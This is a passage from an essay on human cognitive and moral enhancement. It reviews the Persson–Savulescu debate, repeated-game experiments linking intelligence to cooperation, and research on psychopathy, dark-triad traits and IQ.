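Harris objected that if cognitive enhancement were delayed until moral enhancement was safe, effective and universal, people would die in the meantime of diseases that cleverer researchers might have cured. He also pointed out that many disasters are not caused by wickedness. The astronomer Martin Rees had warned that a global village will have its global village idiots, and Harris thought cognitive enhancement might reduce their number.

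The point about idiots can change the result of the earlier calculation. Suppose that each capable person has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe deliberately and a three-in-a-million chance of causing one by accident. If enhancement halved the chance of an accident without changing anyone's motives, the total would fall from 4 in a million to 2.5. The expected number of catastrophes would fall unless the number of capable people grew by 60% or more. Persson and Savulescu accept that incompetence is dangerous too, but reply that they claimed only that moral enhancement is necessary for removing the danger, not that it is sufficient.

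They also deny that they recommended a delay. They had called scientific progress worse in one respect and left open whether its benefits outweighed this. Since the search for moral enhancement depends on science, they ask why people should have to choose between the two. Their later position is fairly clear, but the 2008 paper gave Harris some grounds for his reading. There they wrote that there was a reason not to support cognitive enhancement in the foreseeable future, and that the added risk was unacceptable unless moral enhancement reached everyone. In later work they speculated that technological progress has been for the worse, all things considered, since about the mid-twentieth century, when people first acquired the means to destroy themselves, and will remain so until people can handle those means responsibly.

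Elizabeth Fenton argued in *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010) that if scientific research continues, it may give dangerous people better weapons, but if it stops, nobody will develop the moral enhancement that is supposed to restrain them. She also thought Persson and Savulescu had undervalued what science offers. They had compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of winning a little, since our quality of life is already high. Fenton replied that only the lucky have such a high quality of life, and that someone whose crops have failed or who has an incurable disease stands to gain a great deal.

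Persson and Savulescu replied to her that even a very slight risk of a major catastrophe deserves special weight. How much weight it gets can decide whether enhancement is worth the risk. Suppose enhancement would save a million lives a year through faster medical research but add a one-in-a-thousand chance that everybody dies within ten years. Over those ten years, the research would save ten million people, and the added risk to eight billion people would amount on average to eight million deaths. Enhancement is slightly better than no enhancement on this count, but much worse if the generations that would never be born are included.

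Fenton replied to this too, arguing that failing to enhance people might also endanger human survival, because abler scientists, economists and politicians might be needed to deal with climate change in time. If enhancement adds one chance in a thousand of extinction through weapons but removes two in a thousand from other causes, anyone who gives survival special weight should favour it. Nobody has good estimates of either number, so giving survival special weight makes the question of whether to enhance people more important but doesn't answer it.

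### Knowing what is right and doing it

Another reason Harris gave for not waiting was that better reasoning is itself a large part of moral improvement. Racists, for example, usually hold false beliefs about other groups or generalise recklessly from a few cases. Education, public disapproval and the law have greatly reduced racism over the past century without any drug.

Persson and Savulescu agree that racism partly depends on false beliefs, but think that an underlying hostility to outsiders often remains and can break out when resources are scarce, as they believe it did in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. More generally, people often know what they ought to do and don't do it. This gap between understanding and motivation is central to the position of the Belgrade philosopher Vojin Rakić. He agrees with Persson and Savulescu that cognitive enhancement can't close it, but thinks that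 people should be free to refuse moral enhancement, because survival does not justify every sacrifice. An obvious objection is that someone planning a massacre would not volunteer for moral enhancement.

The gap between belief and motivation is real, but it affects climate change and terrorism differently. A voter who believes that climate change is serious and still opposes every measure against it may need stronger motives more than better arguments. A terrorist who thinks that mass murder is his duty is already motivated, and strengthening his resolve to do what he believes is right would make him worse. Persson and Savulescu can answer that they want to strengthen altruism and a sense of justice in particular, and that someone with enough concern for his victims would not have formed that belief. Harris could say that finding out what is wrong with the belief requires reasoning.

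Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, argue that the two kinds of enhancement cannot be cleanly separated. Improving someone's mind means helping it flourish, which requires more than adding knowledge. They imagine a man called Derek who memorises sports statistics all day while his friendships collapse and he loses the ability to make everyday decisions. He knows more facts than most people but lacks wisdom, and many philosophers consider wisdom incompatible with wickedness. Moral enhancement also involves cognition, because moral emotions involve judgements. Feeling grateful, for instance, requires thinking that somebody has done you a favour.

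This is a persuasive account of a good mind, but a weaker answer to the argument about weapons. By Carter and Gordon's standard, a drug that only improved memory and concentration would fall short of full cognitive enhancement. It would still help someone make a weapon, and companies could sell it even if it made no one wise. Carter and Gordon's practical advice is more useful. They suggest ignoring the labels and asking how well each proposed enhancement would work, whether it would lead people to treat each other better or worse, and whether it would increase the risk from destructive technology.

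### Moral enhancement as a remedy

Thomas Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, defines a moral enhancement as a change that can be expected to give a person morally better motives than before. Persson and Savulescu would count only changes that make people try to do right for its own sake, which excludes swimming lessons for would-be lifeguards and harsher punishments for criminals. They think that altruism and the sense of justice have a biological basis, and cite research suggesting that identical twins resemble each other in both traits and that women are on average more altruistic than men. Even if they are right, it may not be possible to strengthen these traits safely.

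The candidate that attracted the most attention was oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding between mothers and babies. Early experiments suggested that an oxytocin nasal spray made people more trusting, but when researchers repeated the best-known experiment in 2020 with many more participants, they found no overall effect. Persson and Savulescu also report experiments in which oxytocin made people more willing to sacrifice someone of a different race to save several others. A drug that made people fonder of their own group would not help distant strangers, and in a war it might make things worse.

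Even if a drug for moral enhancement worked, a small harmful minority could still cause a catastrophe. If a million people were capable of causing one, halving each person's chance of trying would reduce the risk of at least one attempt from 63% to 39%. To bring the risk back to 1%, moral enhancement would have to prevent 99% of attempts, the same share that defenders would have to stop without it. Treating 95% of the population would achieve very little if the would-be killers were all among the untreated 5%. Harris noticed part of this problem. Persson and Savulescu say that a very few malevolent people are enough to endanger everyone, but they claim at most that moral enhancement could reduce malevolence.

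The remedy suits the second danger, disasters of apathy, much better. These disasters depend on how large numbers of people behave, so changing only some of those people can still help. If a tenth of voters became somewhat more concerned about future generations, that might be enough to pass a carbon tax.

This difference also affects the objection that people disagree about morality. *Human Enhancement, Bioethics, and Moral Diversity* (2026) argues that people don't generally agree on what is right, just or virtuous, and that what counts as good behaviour usually depends on who is judging. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* (2025), the plan for a review of arguments about using psychedelic drugs to improve people morally, reports that the same criticism applies there. The disagreement matters little for mass murder, which almost every moral code condemns. But people do disagree about how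 much they should give up for strangers or for people not yet born, and a government that altered its citizens' feelings on the subject would be using medicine to settle a political dispute.

*Moral enhancement wont work for the very reason it is claimed to be desirable* (2014), a post on the blog of the Oxford centre that Savulescu then directed, asked who would run such a programme. If people are as morally deficient as Persson and Savulescu believe, the officials who design it will be too. Flawed people have often built institutions that behave better than they do, so the project isn't impossible, but the objection is a good reason not to give anyone the power to compel changes in other people's characters. Robert Sparrow's *Better living through chemistry* (2013) goes further, arguing that people are much more likely to misuse any technology for shaping dispositions than to use it for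 good.

Harris objected to compulsion because he thought virtue requires the freedom to do wrong. Persson and Savulescu reply that a person who reliably acts well for good reasons is no less free than someone who is naturally kind. They add that if we are free only because nothing fully determines our choices, no treatment could fully determine them either. This reply may be right about someone who has had the treatment, but it doesn't justify forcing anyone to have it.

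Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2023), try to design a programme without compulsion. They extend Fenton's problem, arguing that postponing cognitive enhancement would also postpone the moral enhancement that people are waiting for, and call this a "spinning wheel of delays". They propose two stages to avoid it. At first, only researchers working on moral enhancement would receive cognitive enhancement, after psychological screening. Once they had produced a safe and effective moral enhancement, anyone could have it, and those who took it could also have cognitive enhancement.

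Persson and Savulescu answer several objections. One of the researchers might be a would-be mass murderer, but they consider this very unlikely in a small, screened group. On the invented numbers used earlier, the chance of an attempt would be 0.1% among a thousand researchers, even without screening. The new methods might leak to the public, but they think this is a smaller risk than continuing without moral enhancement. To the objection that scientists mostly make discoveries in teams, they reply that better memory and concentration would help people work in teams too. The scheme might also increase inequality, but they doubt that this would be as bad as the dangers the scheme is meant to prevent.

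People with dangerous skills are not a random sample of the population, which makes the first answer less comforting. In 2001 somebody mailed anthrax to American journalists and senators and killed five people. The FBI concluded that the culprit was Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines. He died before he could be tried, and a panel of the National Academy of Sciences later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was one of a small number of people with security clearance whose job was to protect others from the disease.

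The second stage would give ordinary people a good reason to accept moral enhancement, but it would work only if nobody could get cognitive enhancement any other way. A would-be killer could buy it illegally or travel to a country with looser rules. The scheme also suits drugs and implants better than reprogenetics. An embryo cannot volunteer, so parents would have to accept moral enhancement on the child's behalf. If the first researchers were to come from edited embryos, the programme would also have to wait for them to grow up.

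## Repeated games between people of higher and lower intelligence

Persson and Savulescu's disasters of apathy happen because each person does better by leaving the effort to others. Economists can recreate this on a small scale in a laboratory, with pairs of players and real money, and see whether people who do well on an intelligence test cooperate more often.

In 2008, the economist Garett Jones reviewed prisoner's-dilemma experiments run at different universities between 1959 and 2003 and found an early sign that more intelligent people might cooperate more. Students cooperated 5 to 8% more often for each additional 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, the American college entrance test. But students at different universities also differ in wealth, field of study and many other ways, so the pattern might have had another cause.

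Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, avoided most of this problem by recruiting students mainly from one university, Warwick, and sorting them by scores on a reasoning test. An earlier working paper version of the study (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) includes appendices that report the results session by session.

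### What a player gains and loses by defecting

In each round, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and earn the following numbers of units:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | Player 48, partner 48 | Player 12, partner 50 |
| **Player defects** | Player 50, partner 12 | Player 25, partner 25 |

After every round, a computer randomly determines whether the same two players play another round. The chance that they do, called the continuation probability, was 0.75 in most sessions and 0.5 in some. When a game ends, everyone starts a new one with a new partner. The random ending matters because players who knew which round was last could defect in it without fear of retaliation.

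Suppose two players have been cooperating and one of them considers defecting. She would get 50 units in that round instead of 48, a gain of 2. If her partner then defected in every later round, her best response would be to defect as well and get 25 per round, 23 less than before. With a continuation probability of 0.75, the expected number of further rounds is 0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + ... = 3, so her expected loss would be 69 units. With a continuation probability of 0.5, the expected number of further rounds is 1, so her expected loss would be only 23.

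For any continuation probability *p*, the expected number of further rounds is *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). Continuing to cooperate pays if

23 × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) ≥ 2,

which is true whenever *p* is at least 2/25, or 0.08. The partner does not even have to hold a grudge. If he punished her once and then forgave her, she would get 12 instead of 48 in the next round, an expected loss of 27 at a continuation probability of 0.75.

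The threshold of 0.08 is too generous for the start of a game, because it assumes that the partner is already cooperating. A new partner might be a conditional cooperator, who starts by cooperating and answers defection with defection, or might defect every time. If he always defects, a player who opens with cooperation loses 13 units, because she gets 12 instead of 25 in the first round and then defects too. If he is a conditional cooperator, cooperating earns her 23 × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) − 2 more than always defecting would. When she thinks the two kinds of partner equally likely, cooperation pays if this gain is at least 13, so

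23 × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) ≥ 15,

which requires *p* to be at least 15/38, or about 0.39.

Both probabilities in the experiment are above 0.39, but cooperating requires much less trust at 0.75 than at 0.5. At 0.75, a player stands to gain 67 units by cooperating with a conditional cooperator and to lose 13 by cooperating with a partner who always defects, so cooperating is the better choice if more than about 16% of partners are conditional cooperators. At 0.5, the potential gain is only 21 units, and the share has to be above 38%.

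### How the groups drifted apart

The study involved 792 participants in several treatments, with 130 in the main comparison, where the continuation probability was 0.75. On the first day, these participants took a test of 30 puzzles from Raven's matrices, in which a person chooses the missing piece of a pattern. Two days later, those with scores above the median played in one session and the rest in another. The higher-scoring groups had solved about 20 puzzles on average and the lower-scoring groups about 14, but they were similar in age, sex and personality.

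The researchers did not tell the students how they had been sorted. When they asked roughly 100 of the students afterwards, only one or two guessed that the sorting had to do with intelligence.

The higher- and lower-scoring groups cooperated about equally often in the first few games. Cooperation then rose to between 80 and 90% in the higher-scoring groups and stayed at about 40% in the lower-scoring ones. Proto and colleagues estimated that about 39% of the higher scorers and 37% of the lower scorers followed a strategy of always defecting in the first five games. By the last five, that share had fallen to 4% among the higher scorers and risen to 44% among the lower scorers.

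The 4% figure covers only 48 of the 66 higher scorers, and the higher-scoring groups also had more practice, because they decided faster and played more rounds in the time available. But when the researchers compared all the players after a similar number of rounds, 21% of the higher scorers always defected, compared with 43% of the lower scorers.

People in the lower-scoring groups who always defected could have expected to earn about 36 units a round instead of 29 if they had switched to conditional cooperation. More than half of the players around them were conditional cooperators, far above the 16% needed to make cooperation worthwhile. The defectors couldn't have known this, because each player saw only their own games, and someone who had met three defectors in a row might reasonably have given up on cooperation. Still, a resident of the unpaved lane who sees only the gain from letting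 the neighbours contribute is more like the players in the lower-scoring groups than those in the higher-scoring ones.

The result is less certain than a sample of 130 students would suggest. Everyone in a session played with everyone else, so one persistent defector could reduce cooperation across the whole session. The students are therefore closer to eight independent cases, four higher-scoring sessions and four lower-scoring ones. Cooperation was higher in the higher-scoring session of every pair, although the gap was small in one pair, partly because a very slow participant limited the number of games.

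### Errors and temptation

Proto and colleagues think the difference comes mainly from mistakes in carrying out a strategy. Psychologists have found that some people can repeat a rule correctly and still fail to follow it, and that people with lower test scores do this more often. In the repeated game, a player may intend to cooperate as long as the partner does, but notice the payoff of 50 for defecting and forget about the next round.

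Such lapses were rare. After both players had cooperated, players defected only about 2.5% of the time overall, though lower scorers did so more often. But small differences in this rate add up over repeated rounds. If each player in a cooperating pair has a 5% chance of lapsing in any round, the chance that at least one lapses during the next three rounds is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. If each has a 1% chance, it is about 6%. A lapse usually provokes retaliation, and both players then start their next games with a worse opinion of people.

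The researchers arrived at this explanation after seeing the prisoner's dilemma results, so they needed other games to test it. In a stag hunt, two players who hunt a stag together get 48 each, a player who hunts a hare gets 25 whatever the other does, and a player who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. Once both are hunting the stag, neither gains by switching. In the battle of the sexes, two players choose between two options, and each prefers a different one. If they choose the same option, the player who prefers it gets 48 and the other gets 25. If they choose different options, both get nothing. The fair solution is to take turns.

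A third game adds a compromise that pays 48 each. If one player holds out for more while the other compromises, the first gets 52 and the second gets 12. If both hold out, they get 10 each. This game contains a temptation like the one in the prisoner's dilemma, which the stag hunt and the ordinary battle of the sexes lack.

| Game | Immediate gain from breaking the pattern | Units per round, lower-scoring groups | Units per round, higher-scoring groups |
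|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, continuation probability 0.75 | 2 | 33.2 | 38.5 |
| Battle of the sexes with a compromise | 4 | 32.9 | 37.5 |
| Stag hunt | None | 44.5 | 45.2 |
| Battle of the sexes | None | 23.1 | 23.9 |

The groups differed clearly in the two games with a temptation but hardly at all in the other two, the battle of the sexes and the stag hunt. In the battle of the sexes, higher-scoring groups were better at starting to take turns, but this made little difference to their earnings, and pairs in both kinds of group kept taking turns equally well once they had started. Lower scorers did about as well as higher scorers in the stag hunt, which suggests that carelessness alone doesn't explain the differences.

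This supports the idea that temptation causes the trouble, but does not prove that giving in to it is a slip. A player who defects after mutual cooperation may have deliberately tried to exploit the partner. The researchers count this as an error because it lowers the player's own expected earnings, whatever the player intended. Impatience for the money is an unlikely explanation, because everyone was paid at the end of the session.

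In the higher-scoring groups, players took longer to defect than to cooperate, while in the lower-scoring groups there was little difference. This suggests that cooperation had become a habit for the higher scorers, which protected them from temptation, and that defecting took more thought. The result is compatible with either account of what the lower scorers were doing.

### When the relationship is likely to be short

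More intelligent people do not seem to cooperate simply because they like it. Another 110 students played the same game with a continuation probability of 0.5, which left less to gain from cooperating. In the lower-scoring groups, cooperation fell from about half of choices to very little. It was also low in most of the higher-scoring groups. The researchers estimated that 60% of higher scorers and 77% of lower scorers always defected in the last five games. They found no higher scorers who always cooperated.

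One of the four higher-scoring sessions was an exception, with cooperation rising until it was almost complete. The working paper's appendix also reports an increase in a second session, though the main text describes that one as roughly stable. The sessions may have differed because roughly 40% of players in the opening games were conditional cooperators, close to the 38% at which cooperation becomes profitable. A few lucky or unlucky meetings early on could then have determined whether cooperation was profitable in a given session.

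The higher scorers followed incentives rather than cooperating unconditionally. Even when the chance of meeting again was 0.75, fewer than one in ten of them always cooperated, and they punished defection at least as reliably as the lower scorers did. They resemble Kant's devils, who keep the peace out of self-interest, and they cooperated more reliably than the lower scorers when players had a good chance of meeting again.

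This gives some support to the commenter's claim in the superbabies exchange that people are nice when they are powerless because they have to be. Cooperation was worthwhile in these games because a partner could retaliate. A player facing someone who always cooperates earns 2 units more in every round by defecting. An increase in this kind of intelligence would do much more to protect people who can retaliate than people who can't, such as those not yet born.

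### Mixed groups

Sorting people by test score is artificial, and it prevents researchers from seeing whether more able players would exploit less able ones. The Warwick researchers therefore also ran sessions in which 110 students of all scores played together. Cooperation rose among both higher and lower scorers. The higher scorers earned more at first, but the gap narrowed towards the end, which suggests they were not learning to exploit the others.

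In *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) compared mixed and separate groups more carefully, with 214 participants in Heidelberg. They used the same payoffs and a continuation probability of 0.75. Estimated IQs ranged from 76 to 106 in the lower half and from 102 to 127 in the upper half.

During the first 20 games, the higher-scoring groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more often than the mixed groups and earned about 2.5 units more per round. The lower-scoring groups cooperated about 22 points less often than the mixed groups and earned 5.6 units less. Mixing therefore lowered the higher scorers' earnings but raised the lower scorers' earnings by more, so average earnings rose by about 1.5 units per round. After the twentieth game, the difference between the higher-scoring and mixed groups was no longer statistically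 clear, while the lower-scoring groups remained just as far behind.

The Heidelberg study also works as a replication in another country. As at Warwick, test scores did not predict whether a player would cooperate in the first round, and the groups' cooperation rates diverged afterwards. But the lower-scoring groups did better than their counterparts at Warwick. The share of their players who always defected fell from just over 40% to just over 20% during the session. Some of the effect of intelligence may therefore be on how quickly people learn to cooperate. If so, a 45-minute experiment would exaggerate how much intelligence matters between people who deal with each other for years.

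The lower scorers in mixed groups seem to have learned from their partners. The researchers estimated that lower scorers chose an action that didn't fit their own strategy about 7% of the time in separate groups and about 4% of the time in mixed groups. They also became more likely to start by cooperating as they met more partners who did the same.

In mixed groups, the higher scorers were less likely to keep cooperating after a partner defected on them than they were in groups of their own kind. The researchers' model can explain this by partners' mistakes, without assuming dislike or contempt. Its strategies range from always cooperating to always defecting. Between these are tit for tat, which copies the partner's last move, and the grim trigger, which never cooperates again after one defection. Forgiving a partner is worthwhile because it restores cooperation, but if partners often make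 mistakes, cooperation soon breaks down again. Forgiveness is therefore worth less as errors become more common, and harsher strategies do better.

In this model, raising everyone's ability would lead to fewer mistakes, so everyone could safely be more forgiving. The model also implies that if only some people became more able, they would have a practical reason to treat the others more strictly than they treat each other.

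### When players know each other's scores

In all these comparisons, the higher scorers did not know that their partners had lower scores. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024) told both players how each had scored. This reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because higher scorers trusted their partners less when they knew that the partner had a lower score.

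The higher scorers' distrust had some basis, since lower scorers defected more often in the earlier experiments, but it was probably excessive. Even in Warwick's lower-scoring groups, more than half of the players were conditional cooperators by the end, so starting with cooperation was still the better choice by a wide margin. If the same was true in the disclosure experiment, the higher scorers lost money by acting on a stereotype, even though it was correct on average.

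The researchers also used two versions of the battle of the sexes. When the two players' payoffs were fairly close, higher scorers tried to force the outcome they preferred, and the pair more often failed to agree and got nothing. Of all the experiments, this one comes closest to showing able people trying to impose their will on others. It did not work well, because a player who insists gets nothing unless the other gives way.

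When the payoffs were further apart, the higher scorers gave way instead. An earlier version of the paper, Proto, Lambrecht and colleagues (2021), reports that disclosing scores then did not significantly change how often players agreed, but that they agreed more often on the outcome that favoured the less intelligent player. The researchers suggest that the large inequality made agreement harder, so players used the difference in scores to decide who should get more. This explains how a difference in scores could help two people agree, but not why they would favour the lower scorer. The higher scorers may have thought it fair, or they may have seen sooner that somebody had to give way.

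What people learn about scores apparently matters. In two extra sessions at Warwick, students who were told their own score and the room's average cooperated about as much as students who were told neither. Two sessions are too few to show that such information has no effect, but being compared with a particular partner may be more divisive than being compared with the room's average.

Outside the laboratory, people often have a good idea of who is cleverer from their jobs, schools or way of talking. If parents chose enhancement openly, the children would probably know who had received it. The results from the anonymous mixed groups are therefore too optimistic for a society where everyone knows who is enhanced, and the disclosure experiment is a better guide.

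### From pairs of students to whole societies

The players were students, a narrow group. We can also learn little from the study about what would happen if people who are already very able became more intelligent. The higher-scoring groups at Warwick were cooperating in up to nine rounds out of ten, which left little room for another 30 IQ points to increase cooperation. In a harder game, cleverer people might cooperate more, or they might find ways to cheat that a choice between two buttons does not allow.

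The stakes were small. Each unit was worth 0.4 pence, so a student who defected on a cooperating partner gained less than a penny and lost at most an expected 28 pence later. The payoffs also made cooperation unusually attractive. Suppose defecting on a cooperator paid 75 units instead of 50, and mutual defection paid 40 instead of 25. At a continuation probability of 0.75, a defector would gain 27 units at once and lose an expected 24 later. Someone who followed incentives closely would then defect, and more intelligent players might be the first to notice that defecting would earn them more.

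A more serious difficulty is that a pair is much simpler than a society. In a pair, each player knows who defected and can punish only that person. If one of the ten households on the unpaved lane refuses to pay for repairs, a neighbour who stops paying in response also punishes the eight who did nothing wrong. The experiments are therefore better evidence about business partners, neighbours with a shared fence or two governments negotiating over tariffs than about climate change. They also leave out people who aren't playing but are affected by the players' choices. Two companies that fix prices are cooperating successfully in a repeated prisoner's dilemma at their customers' expense, and cooperation within ruling groups has harmed outsiders far more.

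The researchers compared people who already differed in intelligence and did not raise anyone's. The groups were alike in personality, sex and age, but they might have differed in something else that enhancement would not change, such as schooling or experience with puzzles and strategy games. The evidence about partners is stronger because the Heidelberg researchers controlled whom people played with. They showed fairly convincingly that playing with higher scorers makes lower scorers cooperate more. They also found that higher scorers cooperate more, but did not establish that intelligence is the cause.

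### Better outcomes from similar motives

In some of the later Warwick sessions, the researchers asked players why they cooperated. The higher-scoring groups were not significantly more likely to say that it was the right thing to do, or that it made them feel nice. The questionnaires covered only some of the players, and people do not always know or admit their own motives, so the study could have missed a modest difference. But the answers are consistent with how the groups played. If the higher scorers had a stronger wish to be good to strangers, they should have cooperated more from the first round, and they didn't.

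Personality had a different effect from intelligence. The researchers also sorted students by agreeableness, which includes altruism and trust. The more agreeable groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, but the difference was small by the end. Groups that scored high on conscientiousness cooperated less, apparently because cautious people did not want to risk trusting a partner who might defect. The groups differed only moderately in personality, so this is weak evidence against moral enhancement, but it suggests that a kinder disposition may get cooperation started without being enough to keep it going.

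One earlier experiment does point to a difference in motives. According to Proto and colleagues, Stephen Burks and colleagues had people play a single game in which the first player can send money to a second, who decides how much to send back. More intelligent people sent more as first players. As second players, they returned more to those who had trusted them and less to those who had not. Since the game was played only once, the second player had nothing to gain by returning money, so incentives can't explain the larger repayments. The participants were trainee truck drivers, so the result is not limited to students.

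However, these people were also quicker to withhold money from someone who had not trusted them, so their willingness to return favours does not mean they wished everyone well. This experiment suggests that if greater intelligence changes motives at all, it makes people more reciprocal, which is good for those who treat them well. In the repeated games, higher scorers earned more for themselves and for each other, but the reasons they gave for cooperating were no kinder than anyone else's.

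## Psychopathy, crime and measured intelligence

The selfishness in the repeated games was mild, since students could cheat a partner out of less than a penny at a time. Psychologists have also tried to measure callousness and the wish to exploit people, and criminologists have compared the intelligence test scores of people who break the law with those of people who don't. Both kinds of research help to show whether clever people are more or less inclined to harm others, although neither involves making anyone cleverer.

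### How psychologists count psychopaths

The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley gave the classic description of psychopathy in 1941. The psychopaths he described seemed normal and often charming, but they lied freely, loved nobody and felt no remorse. He thought some would never commit a crime. He also listed "good intelligence" among their characteristics, and novelists and film-makers have since made the brilliant psychopath a stock character.

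The standard measure of psychopathy today is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which the psychologist Robert Hare published in 1991. A rater interviews the person, reads their files and gives up to two points for each of 20 items, such as lack of remorse, pathological lying and impulsiveness. Researchers usually classify anyone who scores at least 30 out of 40 as a psychopath. Hare developed the checklist with prisoners, and three of the items concern juvenile delinquency, breaches of parole and the variety of crimes a person has committed. A ruthless financier with no criminal record can lose six points on these items, and would then need 30 of the remaining 34 to be classified as a psychopath.

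Questionnaires are quicker because people rate themselves, but their designers disagree about what psychopathy is. Some count boldness and resistance to stress as psychopathic traits, although a good firefighter may have both.

Estimates of how common psychopathy is depend heavily on how it is measured. Sanz-García and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, combined 16 samples of 11,497 adults in total. The overall rate was 4.5%, but only 1.2% when measured with Hare's checklist. Prevalence was higher among men than women, and higher in companies and other organisations than among students or the general public.

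Most research suggests that psychopathy is a matter of degree, so estimates of how common it is depend on where researchers set the cutoff, even when they use a single questionnaire. Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*, gave 682 people a personality test and applied six definitions of psychopathy. Most of the definitions required a person to be at least one standard deviation from the average on three-quarters of the relevant traits. Under these definitions, about 0.55% of people qualified, or roughly four members of the sample. When the researchers required only 60% of the traits, the rate was about 1.65%, three times as high.

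People with more psychopathic traits tend to cause more harm. *Psychopathy and dangerousness*, by Gillespie, Jones and Garofalo, combined ten earlier meta-analyses covering about 77,000 people and found a correlation of 0.28 between psychopathy and measures such as aggression, violence and reoffending, where 0 would mean no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one. Part of this link may be circular, because a checklist that gives points for past crimes will help to predict future ones. The paper also cites estimates that psychopaths make up about 1% of the population and 25% of prisoners. By those estimates, three in four prisoners are not psychopaths, so evidence about psychopathy covers only some of the dispositions that lead people to harm others.

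### Intelligence and dark traits

Psychologists often study psychopathy alongside two other socially harmful traits, narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance) and Machiavellianism (a cold, calculating readiness to manipulate people). They call the three traits the dark triad.

In *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*, O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013) tested two opposing hypotheses about how intelligence relates to psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. The "evil genius" hypothesis is that clever people exploit others more, perhaps because they can avoid the consequences of behaving badly. The "compensatory" hypothesis is that less intelligent people exploit others more, because they find it harder to succeed honestly. The results supported neither hypothesis, as the average correlations between intelligence and the three traits were between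 −0.05 and 0.03 across 48 samples with 10,313 people.

O'Boyle and colleagues left out prisoners and psychiatric patients, who include many of the people who score highest for psychopathy. Two later reviews included these groups and still found only weak correlations with intelligence. Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, used 143 studies and found a correlation of about −0.08 for psychopathy and 0.02 for each of the other two Dark Triad traits. Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell (2018), in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems*, found −0.07 for psychopathy and −0.13 for antisocial personality disorder, a psychiatric diagnosis that depends more on behaviour than on emotions.

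A correlation of −0.07 is tiny. If height had the same correlation with IQ, men with an IQ of 115 would be, on average, about half a centimetre shorter than men with an IQ of 100.

However, an overall correlation close to zero can conceal opposite effects. Hare's checklist covers four groups of traits: a manipulative and grandiose manner, a lack of feeling for others, an impulsive way of life, and antisocial behaviour. The published version of the review, *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems* (2019), found that more intelligent people were slightly more likely to come across as glib and manipulative (a correlation of 0.14) and slightly less likely to be callous (−0.16). Each figure was based on no more than a dozen samples.

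The positive result may partly reflect how raters judge people. An interviewer may rate someone higher for superficial charm just because they are articulate. In *Clarifying the relationship between psychopathy and intelligence*, a study of 253 people outside institutions, those who scored higher for manipulation also had larger vocabularies. But a large vocabulary might also help people manipulate others, so this finding doesn't show whether fluency swayed the raters.

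*Examining the association between childhood cognitive ability and psychopathic traits* (Kavish, Bergstrøm and colleagues, 2020) uses data from a study that followed boys from a working-class area of London from the age of eight, with psychopathy ratings for 292 of them at 48. Boys who scored higher on cognitive tests at eight were slightly less callous and less antisocial as men, but no more or less manipulative. Because they were tested so young, later truancy or prison can't have lowered their scores. Something in their early lives may still have affected both their scores and their characters, although adjusting for their fathers' occupations made almost no difference to the results.

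Some researchers have found stronger links. When Michels combined the original records of 966 people from seven studies, the correlation between intelligence and psychopathy was −0.32, although within most of the studies it was only about −0.1. Michels suggested that each study had covered too narrow a range of people to show the full relationship. But pooling can create a correlation. If one institution holds men with low test scores and high psychopathy ratings, and another holds men with high scores and low ratings, their combined records will show a strong link even if there is none among the men in either place.

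Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Is IQ related to "dark triad" traits, like machiavellianism, narcissism, and sadism?*, reported results from 701 people for the website Clearer Thinking. IQ had a correlation of −0.20 with narcissism, −0.24 with sadism and −0.02 with Machiavellianism. They said they were unsure why their results differed from the meta-analyses. Careless answers may be part of the reason. A person who clicks through a survey without reading it will do badly on the puzzles and also choose many answers in the middle of the sadism scale. Most attentive people reject nearly every statement on such a scale, so the careless person looks unusually sadistic as well as unintelligent. Clever people may also be quicker to notice which answers would make them look bad. If neither problem explains the correlation with sadism, it is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that more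 intelligent people take less pleasure in cruelty.

The link between intelligence and psychopathy may also differ by sex. Sanchez de Ribera and colleagues found a correlation of −0.19 among women and no clear correlation among men. The result for men matters more here because men commit most serious violence, and it gives no reason to expect clever men to be less psychopathic than others.

### What a 30-point rise would do to the numbers

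A hypothetical country has ten million adults, of whom 120,000 are psychopaths, based on the 1.2% rate that Hare's checklist suggests. Everyone's IQ then rises by 30 points on today's scale, and nobody's character changes.

| | Before the rise | After the rise |
|---|---|---|
| People with an IQ above 145 | 13,500 | 1,590,000 |
| Psychopaths among them, if intelligence and psychopathy are unrelated | 162 | 19,000 |
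| Psychopaths among them, if the correlation is −0.07 | 86 | 14,200 |

In its purest form, the force-multiplier claim assumes that intelligence and psychopathy are unrelated. The number of psychopaths with IQs above 145 would then grow about 118-fold, but so would the number of other people above 145, so psychopaths would remain 1.2% of the group.

With a correlation of −0.07 between psychopathy and intelligence, psychopaths are about 0.53 times as common above 145 as in the whole population before the rise, and about 0.74 times as common after it. Their share increases because most of those newly above 145 used to score between 115 and 145, where psychopaths were less rare. The number of very intelligent psychopaths therefore grows about 165-fold, faster than the number of other very intelligent people, although it starts and remains lower.

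These numbers matter more for an attack that one person could carry out alone than for fraud, where a swindler's success depends on how able he is compared with his victims.

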